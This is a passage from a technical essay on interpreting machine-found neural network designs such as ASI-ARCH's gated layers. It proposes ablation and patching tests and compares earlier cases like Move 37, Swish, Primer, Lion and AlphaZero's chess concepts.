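*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) adapted the method to the writes of Gated DeltaNet. Each write is an outer product, so Young gave each feature the same form, v w^T. His examples from Qwen3.5-0.8B include a feature active at punctuation next to list numbers and another active on fragments of newly introduced names.

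Young tested the features by replacing a write with the best-matching feature and comparing the model's final predictions with the original ones. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, the replacement changed the predictions less than deleting the write did. Doing better than deletion is a weak test, though. The median change was 37% of that from deletion in one of the three layers, but over 70% in the other two, where most of the write's effect was therefore missing.

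He also derived a formula for the effect of adding a small multiple ε of a feature to the state at token i. The score of a candidate next word x at token t changes by approximately

ε × (a_(i+1) × ... × a_t) × (w · q_t) × (v · u_x)

where u_x is the vector that the output layer uses to score x. The first bracket is the fraction of the write that survives decay, the second is how strongly the query reads it, and the third is how much the result favours x. For eight features, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variance in the measured changes. In a multi-path layer it would have one more factor, the memory path's gate at token t. This gives a prediction that a researcher could check against measurements: halving the gate should halve the effect.

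The features are less dependable. Training the autoencoder again from a different random start reproduced fewer than 1% of them, and on a model with four billion parameters the replacement test did no better than chance. In the head Young studied most closely, removing every occurrence of the features most similar to single writes raised the loss by only 0.005 bits per token, compared with 0.226 for random writes of the same size. The features are evidently specific, but the model can predict ordinary text almost as well without them. A researcher could find clearly labelled features in each path of an ASI-ARCH layer and still not know whether the layer depends on them.

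### A protocol for PathGateFusionNet

Two small artificial tasks could test whether a trained PathGateFusionNet uses its four paths (copying, short-range, long-range and delta-rule memory) as their names suggest. The predictions below assume that the short-range and long-range paths are convolutions with windows of 7 and 63 tokens. The actual window sizes are in the released code, and the distances in the tasks should match them.

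The copying task uses random letters with occasional commands. The token after an N (for near) repeats the letter five places before the N. The token after an F (for far) repeats the letter 40 places before the F. The token after a digit is always the letter paired with that digit, so no earlier context is necessary. A one-layer model is best because stacked convolutions reach further back. With one layer, the memory's own four-token convolutions reach back only three places, too few to find the near letter.

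The recall task is the one Arora and colleagues used, with 32 key-value pairs and a two-layer model. The distance from the final key to its earlier pair varies, so a convolution with fixed weights can't retrieve the right value, but the memory can because it matches keys by content.

| Path | Where removing it should do most damage | Result that would refute the stated role |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | After a digit | Removing it does as much damage after N and F |
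| Short-range | After N | Removing the long-range path does more damage there |
| Long-range | After F | Removing it does little damage there, alone or with another path |
| Delta-rule memory | At the final key in the recall task | Restoring its output alone doesn't restore the answer |

For each type of position, the researcher would record the gates and contributions, then replace one path's contribution with its average and measure how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Repeating this for all six pairs of paths would show whether one path compensates for another. For the recall task, the researcher would also corrupt a key and restore each path's output separately at the final key.

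To test the router itself, the researcher would take the gates it computed for an N and apply them to an F. If the router selects between a near path and a far path, the model should now answer with the letter five places back, a wrong answer that would rarely occur by chance. If it still gives the letter 40 places back, the gates aren't making the selection. This could easily happen, since the long convolution's window also covers the near letter. Some of its channels could carry the near letter and others the far one, leaving the later feed-forward layer to choose between them.

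The copy path might also fail its test simply because it is redundant on this task, however its gate is set. Networks of this kind normally have a connection that carries each token's vector around the attention layer, so the information is available even without the copy path.

A second version of the recall model should leave out the convolutions inside the memory path. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) compares recurrent memories with and without a four-token convolution, which adds only about 500 parameters and leaves the size of the state unchanged. Without these convolutions, PathGateFusionNet's short-range path would be the natural place to attach each key to its value. If patching shows that this happens there, the path has a role in recall that switching it off in the original model could miss. Training the copying model and the two recall models five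 times each takes 15 runs. Arora and colleagues' runs took between half an hour and five hours, so the whole protocol would probably need at most about 75 hours of computing.

The last step is to repeat the recall test on a PathGateFusionNet trained on ordinary text, because the mechanism in a small model may not carry over. The dictionary test used by Bick and colleagues would suit this. In Llama, removing the aggregate head did more damage as the dictionary grew. If the memory path is responsible for recall, removing it should also do more damage with larger dictionaries, while removing the short-range path should do roughly the same damage at every size. If the damage grew at the same rate for both paths, the memory would not have the special role its designers gave it.

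## Surprising designs from earlier searches and the explanations that followed

In July 2025, Liu, Nan and colleagues titled the first ASI-ARCH paper *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. They compared its designs to Move 37, the most famous move by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The comparison implied that the designs contained insights people had missed. Xu and colleagues changed the title in the October 2026 revision, and the new abstract doesn't mention AlphaGo. Its claims about the designs concern performance rather than insight.

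*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of Move 37 from two people who worked on AlphaGo. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. David Silver recalls that Go players learn from an early age to play it only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who was watching with colleagues in London, says they spent the next hour or two trying to work out what the plan could be.

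*A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture* objects that Move 37 was simple and deep as well as surprising, whereas the ASI-ARCH winners are stacks of gating, routing and residual connections. The best reply is that a new use of a familiar part can be a real discovery. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a standard move, and only the line it was played on was unusual. Similarly, the poker program Libratus beat top professionals in 2017 partly by betting far more than the pot, which strong players had avoided because they associated it with bad play.

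This answers the objection about familiar parts, but the comparison has two other problems. Move 37 broke a rule that players had learned, so it could overturn a definite belief. Researchers had no comparable rule against putting convolutions beside a delta-rule memory and weighting them with a router. Move 37 was also a single choice, so a player can put the stone elsewhere in the same position and study what follows, which is close to an exact ablation. A typical ASI-ARCH design changes several things at once, and each comparison requires a training run.

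### Surprise and understanding

Surprise depends on what people expected before they saw a design, and understanding depends on what they can explain and predict afterwards. Some designs are only surprising, some are only understood, some are both, and some are neither.

| | Explained | Not explained |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | Extortion strategies that M-FOS learned | Move 37 on the day of the game |
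| Not surprising | DeltaNet's ability to revise a stored value | GLU variants |

Agents trained with M-FOS, a 2022 learning method for repeated games, learned to extort their opponents. This surprised the researchers, but theorists had described and explained such strategies about a decade earlier. An extortionate player chooses its responses so that its own gain is a fixed multiple of its opponent's, with both gains measured from what the players get if neither ever cooperates. If the multiple is three, the extorter gains three points for every point its opponent gains.

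Unlike Move 37, DeltaNet was understood when it was designed. Schlag and colleagues built its update rule to replace old values, and why it does so follows from the algebra. The GLU variants were also designed by humans, from familiar parts, but they have no accepted explanation. The ASI-ARCH finalists are probably similar to the GLU variants, because their parts are familiar too and nobody has established which part causes the gains.

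A case can move from one cell to another. Silver said in 2020 that Go players had come to find Move 37 reasonable, and Lanctot points to a 2023 study which found that human play had improved since the arrival of superhuman programs. This is good evidence that people learned something, but players can adopt a strategy without understanding it, or understand it without adopting it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, noticed that a program called Diplodocus played Germany as a naval power, even though fleets could hardly defend the country. He explains that this worked because most opponents playing France didn't see a German fleet as a threat, so they didn't attack. He suspects that the opening would improve his average results, but he doesn't play it because it feels too risky.

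### Swish

An activation function is a simple non-linear function that a network applies to each number in a layer's output. In 2017 the usual choice was ReLU, which returns max(x, 0). Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, proposed replacing it with Swish:

f(x) = x σ(x)

where σ is the sigmoid. Swish is a gate that a number applies to itself. It turns 5 into 4.97, -1 into -0.27 and -5 into -0.03, so it behaves like ReLU far from zero but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs.

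The search combined simple functions into formulas and tried each one in a small image-recognition network. Swish and its close relatives ranked first, ReLU and its relatives ranked second, and complicated formulas did worse than simple ones. However, the first version of the paper, *Swish: A Self-Gated Activation Function*, presented Swish as a human design based on the gates in recurrent networks and mentioned the search only in a footnote, as further support. The later version presented Swish as a discovery of the search. The ASI-ARCH paper changed in the other direction, toward more modest claims about discovery.

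Swish wasn't entirely new. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls it the first activation function to come from an automated search, but credits the plain form above to earlier work by Elfwing and colleagues. A more general form, x σ(βx), is closer to ReLU when the adjustable parameter β is large and closer to a straight line when β is small. GELU, another human-designed function, has nearly the same shape as the plain form.

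In the same paper, Ramachandran and colleagues suggested that Swish benefits from having a lower limit but no upper limit, being smooth, and dipping before it rises. They also admitted that it is difficult to prove why one activation function beats another. The table shows their results on ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset. All four functions in it lack an upper limit, so that property can't explain any differences between the scores.

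| | ReLU | PReLU | Softplus | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a lower limit | Yes | Normally no | Yes | Yes |
| Smooth | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dips before rising | No | Normally no | No | Yes |
| Accuracy, MobileNet (%) | 72.0 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| Accuracy, Inception-v3 (%) | 78.4 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| Accuracy, Inception-v4 (%) | 79.2 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 79.3 |

PReLU normally has none of the three distinguishing properties, yet it ties with Swish on MobileNet, the small network. Ramachandran and colleagues attribute the tie to PReLU's extra trainable parameters, which they say matter more in a small network. Softplus lacks the dip and does at least as well as Swish on both larger networks. Some of these properties may well help, but no one could have predicted the ranking from the properties alone.

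Swish weakened an existing explanation of ReLU. Many researchers thought ReLU worked because its slope is exactly 1 for positive inputs, so the training signal passes through unchanged. The slope of Swish is below 1 for all inputs under about 1.25, but networks of 40 to 50 plain layers reached higher accuracy with Swish than with ReLU. A discovered design can therefore provide evidence about an older one before anyone can explain the new one. A design's success also depends on where it is used. The plain form of Swish, also called SiLU, gave Qiu and colleagues only a small gain when they applied it to the output of attention heads.

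### Cells that learn quickly

From about 2017, researchers used automated searches to design cells, small network blocks that they then stacked many times. *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019) compared the best cells from five popular search methods for image recognition and offered an explanation within about two years of the designs.

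The cells shared a layout. They were wide, meaning that most intermediate nodes took input directly from the cell's inputs, and shallow, meaning that the longest route through the cell had few steps. To find out why searches kept choosing this layout, Shu and colleagues randomly rewired the cells and trained the results. The original cells learned faster and more steadily than the rewired ones. At a high learning rate, one rewired version of a cell named DARTS failed to train. When the researchers kept the wiring and randomly changed the operations, such as swapping a convolution for pooling, the cells learned at nearly the same speed.

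They also offered a mathematical reason, for a simplified cell with only linear operations. In the widest cell, node i computes W_i x directly from the input x. In the narrowest, each node feeds the next, so node i computes

W_i W_(i-1) ... W_1 x

A change to one matrix in the chain then affects everything after it. Shu and colleagues prove an upper bound on how abruptly the gradient for W_i can change, and in the narrow cell this bound is multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of each earlier matrix. If each of these eigenvalues is 1.5, the bound for the fifth node is 1.5⁴ (about five) times as large. Training has to take smaller steps when the gradient changes abruptly. The argument depends on most of these eigenvalues being above 1, since smaller ones would shrink the bound.

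Most of the searches evaluated cells after very little training, so they favoured cells that learn quickly, which weren't always the best after full training. For four of the five designs, at least one randomly rewired version had higher final accuracy than the original. Shu and colleagues also rewired all five cells to be as wide and shallow as possible. This lowered the error rate of all five on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, but raised it for all five on Tiny-ImageNet and for four of the five on CIFAR-10. The changes on CIFAR-10 were at most 0.19 points, which could easily be chance.

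The study explains why the searches selected these cells, but it doesn't show that the cells are better. The same explanation could apply to gated routing. Parallel paths make the ASI-ARCH layers wide and shallow in roughly this sense, and the search evaluated them after short training runs. If the search selected these layers mainly because they learn quickly, their lead over DeltaNet should shrink with longer training.

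The published results allow a rough comparison of two finalists with DeltaNet after different amounts of training, at one model size, 340 million parameters. After one billion tokens, ContentSharpRouter's training loss was 0.083 below DeltaNet's and FusionGatedFIRNet's was 0.101 below. After 15 billion tokens, the differences in log perplexity on Wikipedia, which is on the same scale as loss, were 0.022 and 0.039. These smaller differences fit the fast-learning account, but the text differs as well as the amount of training, and on LAMBADA the differences after 15 billion tokens were 0.14 and 0.23. A better test would measure the loss of DeltaNet and a finalist on the same held-out text throughout one long run, and a lead that stayed constant to the end would count against the account.

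### Primer and the GLU variants

*Primer* (2021) describes a search for more efficient transformers. Two changes produced most of the efficiency gain. The first replaced ReLU with its square in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The second added a depthwise convolution after the projections that produce the queries, keys and values, so that each coordinate of these vectors became a weighted sum of its values across neighbouring tokens.

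A plausible explanation for Primer's convolution came about four years later, from a study of other models. Arora and colleagues found that the convolution in Mamba lets one layer do a lookup that otherwise takes two, and the convolution in Primer may do the same. Mamba needed a window of only two tokens, which fits *Primer*'s finding that wider convolutions did not improve performance and in several cases hurt it. If the convolution helped simply by providing more local context, a wider one should have been at least as good. Patching a trained Primer model would test the explanation directly.

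The squared ReLU is harder to explain, but a little algebra relates it to a family of human designs. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, a researcher at Google, tested gated feed-forward layers in a paper titled *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. GLU stands for gated linear unit. These layers multiply two projections of the same token:

f(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where f can be a sigmoid, ReLU, GELU or Swish. With ReLU as f and the same matrix for W and V, each coordinate z of Wx becomes max(z, 0) × z, which is the square of ReLU. So the search had found a gated layer in which each number gates itself, much as it does in Swish. *Primer* also notes the overlap with GLU variants and reports that the squared ReLU worked better than they did in transformer language models.

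This places the squared ReLU in a known family without explaining why the family works. Shazeer wrote that he had no explanation either, and jokingly attributed the success of the GLU variants, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Designers often lack an explanation, and Shazeer lacked one even though he had chosen the designs himself and their equations were easy to understand. Llama and other later language models use the variant with Swish anyway. A human designer may therefore have no more of an explanation than a search program does, but a person can say so, whereas ASI-ARCH's prompts required a justification for every change.

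### Lion

Lion is an optimizer that researchers at Google found with a program search and published in February 2023. For each parameter x, it averages the current gradient with past ones and keeps only the sign of the result, s. The update is

x_t = (1 - ηλ) x_(t-1) - η s_t

where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. Updates based on signs were already known, so Lion was another new combination of familiar parts.

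About eight months later, Lizhang Chen and colleagues published an explanation titled *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*. They showed that Lion minimises the loss while keeping every parameter between -1/λ and 1/λ. The limits are easy to check. Since s is never larger than 1 in size, a parameter that starts within them can reach at most

(1 - ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ

after one step, so it can't leave. With λ = 0.5, for example, it stays between -2 and 2. A parameter that starts outside moves towards the limits, because each step multiplies its excess by at most 1 - ηλ. The harder part of the proof shows that training also makes progress on the loss, using a quantity that keeps decreasing during training.

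This is an advance because it shows that a rule found by trial and error solves a well-defined problem, and it predicts what changing λ will do. But it doesn't explain why Lion should beat AdamW, the standard optimizer. In 2024 Xie and Li proved that AdamW, when it converges, reaches a solution under the same kind of limit on its parameters, so that limit can't account for a difference between the two. The regression view of linear attention has the same weakness.

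### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas from it that were new to human players. They released the work in 2023, about six years after AlphaZero, and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

They started with positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to a worse alternative. They recorded the network's internal vectors along both lines and looked for a direction v that separates them:

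v · z_chosen > v · z_rejected

for as many pairs as possible, with most entries of v equal to zero. Each such direction is a candidate concept. It may correspond to a plan that takes several moves, which would be hard to see in any single position.

Many candidates were presumably useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. They tested each concept for novelty by checking whether vectors from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than vectors from human games could. They then tested whether it could be taught by training a weaker version of the network on positions that showed it clearly, and kept it only if that network then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions that involved the concept.

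The last step was to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters. The players first solved a set of puzzles, then studied puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first set. Because the final puzzles were new, memorising solutions would not have been enough. But there were only four players, and each was compared with their own earlier score, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The players also learned from moves rather than from a written theory, so they may be able to use a concept without being able to say why it works.

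The study still uses a stricter standard than most explanations of discovered layers, because it counts something as learned only if it helps with new cases. Researchers could apply the same standard to ASI-ARCH by giving engineers the prediction test suggested earlier for its motivations. The engineers would see only the code for 50 pairs of designs and try to pick the one with the lower loss in each pair. They would then study the results for other pairs and try again with 50 new ones. Someone guessing would get about 25 right on average, and would get 32 or more only about 3% of the time. If the engineers scored near 25 before studying the results and well above 32 afterwards, they would have learned something from the designs about what makes such layers work. If they stayed near 25, they would not yet have learned how to recognise the better layers that the search had produced.
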